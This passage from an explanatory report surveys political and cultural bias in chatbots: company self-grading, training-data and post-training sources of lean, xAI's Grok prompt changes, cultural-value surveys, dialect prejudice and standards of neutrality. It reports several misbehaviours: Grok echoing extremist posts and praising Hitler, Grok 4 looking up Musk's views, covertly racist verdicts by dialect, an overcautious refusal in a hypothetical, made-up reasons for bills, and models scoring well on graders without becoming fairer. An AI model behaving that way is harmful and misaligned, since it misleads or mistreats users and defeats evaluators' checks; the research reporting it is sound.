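The most favourable figures for ChatGPT and Claude come from the companies that make them, and each company used its own model as the grader. Hall objects to this in *AI’s Political Architecture*. If training has given a model a political lean, the model may fail to see that lean in an answer, much as partisans rarely think they are biased. He adds that the public won't trust marks that companies give themselves. (Hall has an interest in the industry too, as a paid adviser to Meta, which makes Llama.)

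Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against two other models. It agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 94 per cent of the time, and with GPT-5 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. This shows that the models apply the rules consistently, but two models that overlook the same kinds of bias would also agree. According to Anthropic, the largest disagreement was over Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive, while Claude failed them.

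Westwood's team compared models' judgments with readers' and found that the models were poor at predicting whether people would see a slant. "You can't use an AI to predict user perceptions accurately right now," Hall said in 2025. Newer models may do better, and readers aren't always right, but a company that wants people of both parties to trust its chatbot needs to know what they think of its answers.

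There is less evidence that graders favour their own company's models. Claude rated Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. Model judges also do not always overlook a left lean. The judges in PoliticsBench made the opposite mistake when they rated a balanced answer as left-leaning.

A company's other choices may matter more than its choice of grader. The company selects the prompts, defines bias, decides which system prompts to include, and can train its model towards the same standard. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Both are sensible ways to reduce bias, but a model that has learned what a grader rewards can score better without becoming fairer in ways the grader doesn't measure. A new survey of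 readers, using questions the company hasn't seen, would show whether the improvement is real.

Stray and colleagues complain that the companies' tests are proprietary and their methods opaque. This describes OpenAI's test better than Anthropic's. Anyone can download Anthropic's prompts, replace Claude with another grader and run the test again. OpenAI published sample prompts and a simplified version of its grading instructions, and only OpenAI has access to the traffic behind its lowest figure. Researchers could ask volunteers to share their chats, as the Princeton group did, but they would need a lot of them, because if one answer in 10,000 is biased, a collection of 30,000 ordinary answers would contain about three biased ones.

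## Where a chatbot's political lean comes from

A political lean can enter a chatbot in pre-training, in post-training or through the system prompt. OpenAI keeps its training text private, so most of the evidence comes from open models, whose developers release the weights and sometimes the training text.

### The politics of training text

Rozado (2023), in *Danger in the Machine*, pointed to the people who write much of what a model learns from. News organisations, universities and social media companies produce a lot of influential text, and most of their professionals are on the left. According to a summary in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), Shangbin Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that the slant of a model's training text predicted its behaviour on contested topics. The models they tested were spread across the Political Compass, and several were of an older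 kind, such as BERT.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted the political documents in samples from six open training sets. Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. These are the figures from the paper's 2026 revision:

| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
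|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pre-training of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

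The post-training sets contain less political content than the pre-training sets, but that content is much more one-sided. The real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. On news articles that people had already rated, the two sorting models recognised 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, and they often labelled the rest neutral. Hall expects this mistake from a judge that itself leans left.

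Ceron and colleagues then compared the political positions in the training text with those of the models on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They measured how far the documents supported or opposed a policy on each issue, and tested the models with 239 statements from European election quizzes. Where the text was more one-sided, the model usually was too, with an average correlation of 0.88. On law and order, most of the training sets were nearly balanced and most of the models showed no clear leaning.

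This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four pre-training sets are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match text it had never seen almost as well. Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, and they leave it to later research to test whether changing the text would change the model. They also cite *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which found a strong correlation for American court cases, but only two of the eight models in that study had trained on exactly the text used for the comparison.

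The lean seems to exist before post-training starts. After pre-training alone, OLMo 3 leaned the same way as the finished model, but less consistently. Other biases also start early. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that models pick up social stereotypes near the beginning of pre-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that pre-training affects models' systematic errors of judgement much more than later training does.

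### What post-training changes

The best-known evidence against this account comes from Rozado. Besides the 24 chat models that mostly leaned left, he gave his quizzes to five models that had only gone through pre-training, and all five scored close to the centre. These scores are weak evidence that post-training creates the lean, because a program that picks answers at random also scores close to the centre, and these models did little better than that. On average, 42 per cent of their replies were unusable. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with his software about the model's answer only 56 per cent of the time. He called the comparison inconclusive.

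In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before and after post-training by having it finish sentences rather than answer quizzes. Before post-training, the model took whichever side the opening words suggested. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and said federal DEI programmes were "not only a good idea, they are the law". After post-training, it described both policies neutrally. When asked about abortion, it called the topic complex and began listing arguments for each side.

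Tam thinks the left lean in other studies may come from forced choices. This may be true of some questionnaires, but it can't explain the slant that thousands of readers saw in answers the models wrote freely. The model she studied was also small and two years old. She found that the model's neutrality was shallow. The internal pattern that separates Republican from Democratic language survived post-training, and strengthening it could still produce partisan text.

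Post-training can also push a model towards one side. Bladon and Bent gave seven open models invented disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They tested each model before and after post-training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China before post-training, but afterwards favoured China at average odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction one would expect from their maker's home country, but with only seven models, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

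National loyalty is separate from left-right lean, which post-training may change only modestly. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports small or moderate effects on most questions, with a few reversals, such as on stay-at-home parenting. Post-training evidently has no fixed political direction. It made Llama more balanced and Qwen more favourable to China, and most of OLMo 3's political training examples leaned left.

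### Raters and reward models

Like Altman, Rozado suspected that the lean came from the human raters or the instructions they worked from. Neither gave figures for the raters' politics. Later researchers have mostly studied datasets and models, which are much easier to access than the raters. Bladon and Bent mention "the humans" in their title but did not study any people, and the shift they found could equally come from written rules or from example answers that another model produced.

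The evidence about reward models is better, because anyone with access to one can give it two statements and see which scores higher. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, did this with 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. They started with three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference judgments, and all three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

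The researchers then trained reward models to prefer truth instead. They used four collections of true and false statements, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the little political content these contained. They trained models of three sizes on each collection, making twelve in total. Eleven favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

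The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that the truth leans left. The truth-trained models preferred the left-leaning statement much more strongly on labour unions than on climate change, although there is far more scientific evidence about the climate. On taxes and the death penalty, they preferred the right-leaning statement. Fulay and colleagues could not explain the pattern.

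The test statements may have contributed to the lean. GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and the right-leaning statements, and if it made the left-leaning ones sound more like a textbook, a reward model trained on textbook facts would score them higher. The researchers checked for the simplest form of this problem by training a much cruder program that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for one of the four collections but not the other three.

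### Grok's new instructions, July 2025

A company can also change a finished chatbot's politics by rewriting its system prompt, as Musk's xAI did with Grok. In June 2025, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that on 7 July xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. Users soon reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation.

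On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late the previous evening had accidentally restored some old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok echoed extremist posts for 16 hours before xAI switched it off.

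Outsiders can't fully check this account. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people didn't appear in the system prompt history xAI had published.

The New York Times tested Grok's political lean by putting 41 questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation to it through the API, using the system prompts xAI had written at different times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The answers had moved to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

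A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The instructions therefore explain much of the public chatbot's slant. On 15 July xAI changed them again, restoring an earlier version that still allowed politically incorrect answers.

A chatbot can evidently also take on its owner's politics without being told to. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, though nobody had written this into its instructions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that it didn't do this when asked about the best type of mango. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that it had no opinions but belonged to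 xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

### How easily a lean can be moved

In 2023, Rozado created RightWingGPT by retraining a model closely related to the one behind ChatGPT, at a computing cost of less than $300. He gave the model a short extra round of training, known as fine-tuning, on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers, which he multiplied by having another model rephrase the questions. RightWingGPT scored right of centre on quizzes that he hadn't used for the training.

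He later did the same with GPT-3.5, using about 32,000 passages from sources such as National Review and the economist Thomas Sowell. A second version, trained on The Atlantic and The New Yorker, moved left, and a third, trained on writing meant to reduce polarisation, ended up near the centre. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes how researchers there trained a right-leaning model on posts from Truth Social and a left-leaning one on political discussions from Reddit.

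Giving a model a role without retraining it has more mixed results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open models take the Political Compass test as 200,000 characters, including a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a historian from Ankara. The answers stayed mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant. When the label "right-authoritarian" was added to the descriptions, every model moved to the right. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 points on economics and 7.2 on social questions. This shows only that the models can give right-wing answers when asked to.

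Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They first assigned the models a left-wing or right-wing role in the system prompt. Most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers, even when the prompt listed positions on nine issues. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were among the few that did change them. The researchers then put four sample questions with partisan answers in the user's message instead. This shifted the models' answers much more, especially on economic questions and in newer and larger models.

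It isn't obvious why the system prompt mattered so much for Grok and so little for most of these models. Many of them were small or old, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The form of the answer may also matter, since an instruction about which sources to distrust can change more in a paragraph than in a single "yes".

### Why conservative chatbots still answer from the left

Grok and Gab's Arya still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones in the Washington Post's test, even though RightWingGPT cost only $300 to build. This is probably partly because their training data resembles their competitors'. The large open training sets all have a similar political make-up, and a company that collects its text from the same web will probably end up with much the same mix. Rozado adds that developers may have trained their chatbots on answers from ChatGPT, which would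 pass on its lean, though he doubts that this could account for every model he tested.

xAI's instructions also asked for less than people tend to assume. They allowed politically incorrect claims only if these were "well substantiated", and the model still had to judge which claims met that standard. If its training had taught it that the evidence on discrimination favours the left, an instruction to follow the evidence would keep its answers there. That may be why some of Grok's answers on social issues moved the wrong way from Musk's point of view.

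A company could go further and fine-tune its chatbot on conservative answers, as Rozado did. But he needed a model that would pass political quizzes, while xAI has to sell one that can also write code and answer medical questions. The two companies' difficulties show that an owner's wishes and a few lines of instructions aren't enough to make a capable conservative chatbot, but not that making one is impossible.

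### Four explanations

People who accept that chatbots lean left still disagree about the reason. The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Chatbots lean the way their owners do, and the lean changes when the owners want it to. |
| A by-product of sources and raters | Rival companies' chatbots share a lean that nobody asked for, and it is strongest where the training material is most one-sided. |
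| Closeness to fact or expert opinion | The lean appears on questions that evidence can settle and fades on questions of value. More accurate models lean further. |
| Training for harmlessness and fairness | Every model with this training leans left, and a company can remove the lean only by making the model more harmful or less honest. |

Deliberate design explains part of what happened to Grok, whose instructions are public and whose owner, Musk, had announced his aim. It doesn't explain the industry as a whole well, because chatbots from companies with very different owners, including Musk's, lean the same way. Rozado, whose work critics of ChatGPT often cite, warns against reading his results as evidence of intent. Intent is also hard to establish from outside. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model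 gave different answers on abortion and was more willing to answer conservatives, but the study could not determine whether xAI had intended these changes. A company can also choose a policy without intending its results, as with Gemini's pictures.

The by-product explanation fits the widest range of evidence. It accounts for the similarity between rival chatbots, the skew in the open training sets, and the chatbots' weak views on law and order, a topic on which the training text was balanced. Its main gap is the lack of information about raters.

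Factual accuracy must explain some of the lean. A chatbot that accepts the evidence on climate change will agree more often with the party that accepts it too. But readers also saw a left slant on the death penalty, which is largely a question of values. The evidence on whether model size is related to the lean is mixed. A 2025 study by Exler and colleagues, cited in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning parties, while Peng and colleagues found size a poor predictor across 43 models.

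### Must a harmless chatbot lean left?

The fourth explanation comes from Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*. He argues that the lean follows from what companies are trying to achieve:

1. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and countering old prejudices. These are progressive goals.
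3. Honesty means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often, for example on climate change and vaccines.
4. Values that conservatives stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, are missing from the companies' training rules.

A model that meets these standards must therefore lean left, and researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against harmlessness and honesty. To support the link between the left and harm reduction, Hagendorff cites research finding, for instance, that liberals score higher on openness and that left-led governments tend to reduce inequality.

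His third premise is the strongest. If one party's voters are more likely to reject a well-established finding, an honest chatbot will disagree with them more often, and making it less accurate to correct this would be wrong. But this argument applies only to disputes about facts, so it doesn't justify a chatbot's opposition to the death penalty, for example.

The second premise is weaker, because conservatives care about harm and fairness too. Hagendorff calls loyalty, authority and sanctity "additional priorities", which implies that conservatives hold them alongside the others. The two sides often disagree about who is being harmed and what is fair. An opponent of abortion sees harm to an unborn child. A supporter of the death penalty may think that letting a murderer live is unfair to the victim, and a critic of affirmative action objects to it because it treats people differently by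 race. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle these questions, so a chatbot's raters and rule-writers have to decide whose harm counts.

The research on governments doesn't close this gap. Even if left-led governments reduce inequality, a chatbot asked about a particular tax still has to weigh equality against other things people want. Whether liberals are more open-minded is also irrelevant here, since the personality of the people who hold an opinion doesn't make it harmful.

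The fourth premise counts against the word "inevitability". If the lean depends on companies leaving out loyalty and authority, the companies could include those values. The lean would then result from a choice about which values to train for, and critics are entitled to dispute that choice. Hagendorff also relies on Rozado for the claim that post-training introduces the lean, although Rozado considered his evidence on this inconclusive.

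Hagendorff's argument has the most trouble explaining why chatbots differ. Google trains Gemini to avoid harm just as OpenAI trains ChatGPT, yet in the Post's test Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while GPT-5.5 mostly gave only the left's. Hagendorff could reply with a weaker claim, that models trained this way tend to choose the left-leaning answer when they have to choose. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the five other models in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests did so. He could also reply that giving both sides is itself a failure to oppose harm, but this is less plausible, because few people would say it about an answer on tax rates.

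## Cultural bias and bias against minority groups

Most tests of political leaning compare a chatbot's answers with the positions of one country's parties. Other studies examine which countries' people its answers most resemble. A chatbot could satisfy Americans of both parties and still have a cultural bias, a tendency to treat the values or customs of some societies as the default. An older complaint is that language models treat minorities worse than other people, and there is good evidence that some of the models conservatives called woke did so.

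### Which humans?

Researchers usually test chatbots for cultural bias with the World Values Survey, in which representative samples of people in about 120 countries and territories answer the same questions about religion, family, trust and politics. They give a chatbot the questions and measure how far its answers are from each country's.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to claims that language models give "human" answers, since people in different societies answer differently. They gave an OpenAI model a survey, sampling 1,000 answers per question, and compared the results with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country's culture differed from America's, the less the model's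 answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries).

The model also grouped words as Westerners do. When asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, Westerners are more likely to choose hair and beard because they are the same kind of thing, while people elsewhere more often choose hair and shampoo because people wash hair with shampoo. Across 20 such puzzles, the model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

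### GPT-4o on a map of values

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this kind. Its 2024 version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

The researchers used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, such as how important God is and whether abortion can be justified. A standard statistical method reduces each country's ten average answers to two scores, which give its position on a map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

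They then told each model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". They repeated this with nine other wordings for every model except GPT-3, and put the averaged answers on the same map as 107 countries and territories. They measured the distance between a model and a country in a straight line, so a model 3 units from a country on one axis and 2 on the other is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, units away.

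GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the other axis. These results could reflect the models' own default values or how they represent an average human being. If they reflect the latter, the models were wrong, because the average person's values are not very similar to a Finn's.

Tao and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to tell the model that it was a person born and living in a particular country. This brought GPT-4o closer to 71 per cent of the countries and took it further from most of the others, sometimes by a long way:

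| Country | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

GPT-4o matched the Finns much better when nobody had told it to answer as one.

### Have newer models improved?

Newer models also lean Western. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from China. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, all on the self-expression side.

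They had less confidence in the map's precision. Changing the tone of the system prompt moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. In 42 per cent of the combinations of model and question, chance and rewording changed a model's answers by more than the models differed from one another. This makes rankings of models by culture less reliable. It casts much less doubt on the finding that the models all lean the same way, because a shared lean does not add to the differences between them.

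Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that training text explains the lean, since three Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text shared it. Their other example, AceGPT, is weaker because the model, which was built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride and so had no position on the map. They also asked every question in English.

Naming the country in the prompt works better with the newest models. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how a population would divide among the answers to each question. When the prompt named no country, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries in the study, on a smaller scale than Tao's. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so always answering with the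 world average would have been more accurate. Naming the country reduced the error to between 0.15 and 0.24.

The reduction was about 65 per cent for GPT-5.5, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o in the older study. Some of the improvement may come from the method, since estimating how a population divides is a different task from answering as one of its members. The errors were also uneven, and four of the five countries and territories that the models placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The models' answers were out of date, matching surveys taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one, and adding the year to the prompt didn't help.

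Not every recent model adapts well. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) used a different 24-question survey and compared models' answers only with results from the United States and China. Answers from GPT-5 and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek closely matched the American results. They remained far from the Chinese results, even when the researchers wrote in Chinese or told the models to answer for China. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adapted better.

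### Asking in another language

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested whether a chatbot takes on local values when someone writes to it in the local language. The study used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and covered seven languages and 13 countries. It measured the gap between a model's answers and those of the matching population on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed the gap compared with a plain question in English. A negative number means that the gap grew.

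| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language changed the model's answers but hardly brought them closer to those of people who speak that language. Asking the model to predict someone else's answer usually worked best. Even then, GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the gap between its answers and people's, though a single answer could never have closed all of it. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found much the same for moral questions. Their model's answers varied with the language but didn't reproduce the differences between countries, and they fitted Western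 populations best.

Language also affects what a model presents as neutral. *Clash of Languages*, published in November 2026, tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. Software then measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's passages for and against. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the variation that the researchers could attribute to language, topic or model, and the choice of model accounted for 12 per cent.

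Together, these three factors explained only 12 per cent of the variation. Nearly all the rest came from differences between the ten prompts in each set. Language explained about 7 per cent of the total, and the choice of model between 1 and 2 per cent. Translation may also account for some of the language effect. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language.

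The effect of each language depended on the topic, so none was consistently more conservative. In all 16 languages, the models hedged more when arguing against a position, such as support for gender policies, than when arguing for it.

Other studies differ on how much language matters. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian lean in English and more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. On disputes between countries, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese, whereas Alali and colleagues found that language mattered more than any other factor they varied.

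Consistency across languages also varies by model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4's votes were consistent across the four languages 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a Mistral model.

### Why American labels don't travel

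The Washington Post counted GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare and its opposition to the death penalty as left-leaning in its test. But in Britain, Conservative governments have run a tax-funded health service for decades. Every country in the European Union has abolished the death penalty, so a British or Danish politician could give the same two answers without revealing their party.

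Opinions that go together in America don't always go together elsewhere, so moving the centre of the scale wouldn't solve the problem. In the survey data that Wedgwood and colleagues used, China is well below the world average in religiosity, like Britain and Canada, but its people have unusually high trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 got China's religiosity right but not its trust in institutions. A model that assumed every non-Western country was simply more conservative than America would make many such mistakes.

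Switzerland has six major parties, including the Green Liberals, who combine environmental policies with market economics and have no American equivalent. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire. They generally agreed more with left-wing parties than right-wing ones, but for 37 of them agreement didn't fall steadily from left to right, most often because they agreed most with the Green Liberals. An American test would have recorded all of them as leaning left.

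On the referendums, most models were closest to centre and centre-right parties. Barmettler takes this as a sign that a political lean on abstract questions may not carry over to real decisions. Another possible explanation is that the models learned some of the results in training. GPT-5.4 picked the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes, all held between 2021 and 2026.

In smaller countries, a chatbot's lack of local knowledge may matter more than its political bias. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to reconstruct the official reasons for 15 Romanian bills. The models did well on routine bills, such as those putting European Union directives into national law, but made up plausible reasons for more unusual ones. Lucau and Voicu conclude that the main risk to legislators is the models' lack of contextual knowledge rather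 than a stable political bias. Their scores support the conclusion about contextual knowledge, but they measured how closely the answers matched the official reasons, so they can't show how large the political bias was.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Comparing countries also hides the minorities within them. A model that answers perfectly for the average American may still treat black Americans unfairly.

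*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) tested for prejudice without mentioning race. It used African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many black Americans speak. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its match in standard American English began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with their translations, and a second set of tweets that didn't match in meaning.

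The tests covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, such as "brilliant", but those for speakers of African American English were all negative, such as "lazy". Other dialects and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English can't explain it.

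The prejudice also affected decisions. The models were more likely to match speakers of the dialect with jobs such as cook or guard, and less likely to match them with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials, the only evidence was a text written by the defendant:

| Decision, averaged over the models tested | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
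| Sentenced to death rather than life for murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The figures show that dialect alone could change a model's verdict, even though a tweet about bad dreams is not evidence of guilt in any dialect. They don't estimate what would happen in a real court, since no court works like this. Even if the job results reflect a real link between dialect and occupation, an employer who used that link would be judging applicants by their group.

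The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results don't show whether the chatbots of 2026 have the same prejudice. The surveys of newer models don't show this either, because they test what models say about nations rather than how they treat individuals. Repeating the original test exactly may be difficult because it requires the probabilities of individual words, and OpenAI already restricted access to these for GPT-4. But anyone can still test a chatbot by sending it matched texts many times and counting its decisions.

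### How a model can be polite and unfair

Training on human feedback seems to have made the models' descriptions of black people more positive without improving their descriptions of people who speak African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives the models associated with each group from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.2 to 1.0 for direct questions about African Americans but stayed at about −1 for speakers of the dialect. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

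There is good reason to expect such a result, though. Developers filter out open racism and raters mark it down because they recognise it, but Hofmann and colleagues point out that the common collections of rated answers include no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The problem is also harder for raters to spot because they normally compare two answers to the same prompt. If a model suggests a job as a cook to one applicant and a job as an economist to another who wrote the same thing in standard English, each suggestion looks harmless on its own, and raters would never see the two side by side.

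Conservatives who found ChatGPT absurdly cautious about offensive language and researchers who found racial prejudice in its models could both be right. The version of ChatGPT that rejected using a racial slur even to stop a hypothetical nuclear bomb ran on GPT-3.5, and a model of the same generation was among those that associated a black dialect with laziness. Motoki and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 leaned left.

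A model's left-leaning opinions are a separate issue from unequal treatment in its decisions about people. Training against offensive language may push a model's opinions to the left, as Hagendorff argues, without changing its decisions. Moving a chatbot's opinions to the right would give a company no reason to expect fairer decisions either.

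## What a neutral answer would be, and the rules companies write for it

The tests described so far use different standards for a neutral answer. Anthropic checks whether a model helps both sides equally, the Washington Post counted arguments, and Santurkar and colleagues compared answers with opinion polls. A chatbot can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a company writing rules for its models has to choose one standard or combine several.

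### Six standards and three questions

People who ask for neutrality usually have one of these in mind:

- Equal space. The answer gives each side the same number of words and arguments.
- Public opinion. The answer gives each view weight in proportion to the share of the public that holds it.
- Expert consensus. The answer reports what most specialists have concluded, and treats a question as open only if they disagree.
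- Refusal. The model takes no position and, in the strict version, gives no answer at all.
- Swapped sides. If the user exchanges the sides named in a request, the model is just as helpful and its tone stays the same.
- Fit to the user. The answer reflects the values of the person asking.

The table applies them to a question of fact, a question mostly of values, and a question of values on which the law is clear.

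| Standard | Are humans warming the climate? | Should the death penalty be abolished? | May a country conquer territory for its resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Half yes, half no | Half yes, half no | Half yes, half no |
| Public opinion (United States) | Mostly yes, with a large minority for no | Leans towards no | Mostly no |
| Expert consensus | Yes | Evidence on deterrence and cost, but no verdict | International law forbids it |
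| Refusal | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Swapped sides | Equally good essays for yes and no | Equally good essays for yes and no | The same answer whichever country invades |
| Fit to the user | No, if the user is a sceptic | No, if the user supports executions | Yes, if the user admires empires |

Giving both sides equal space misleads readers about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the world's governments, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet, yet half the answer would go to the opposite view. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this fault "both-sidesism". Equal space also rewards anyone who can manufacture a second side, since an oil company could get half of every answer on the subject by paying for a few contrarian reports.

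Expert consensus works much better on the climate but is little help on the death penalty. Researchers can study whether executions deter murder (in 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies hadn't established whether they do), but no finding can settle whether a murderer deserves to die. This standard also lets people pass off specialists' values as expertise. If most criminologists oppose the death penalty, a chatbot could report their opposition as though it were a research finding that the death penalty is wrong.

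Public opinion at least addresses questions of value. But the answer depends on which public the company polls, and majorities can be badly wrong. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriages between black and white people.

Gemini was the only chatbot in the Post's test to offer an argument in favour of conquest. The other five were biased if neutrality means giving each side equal space. If it means following expert consensus, any good answer would mention that the United Nations Charter forbids conquest. But expert consensus changes, and international lawyers generally accepted conquest as a lawful way to acquire territory until the early twentieth century. An answer based on their views in 1890 would have been in favour of it.

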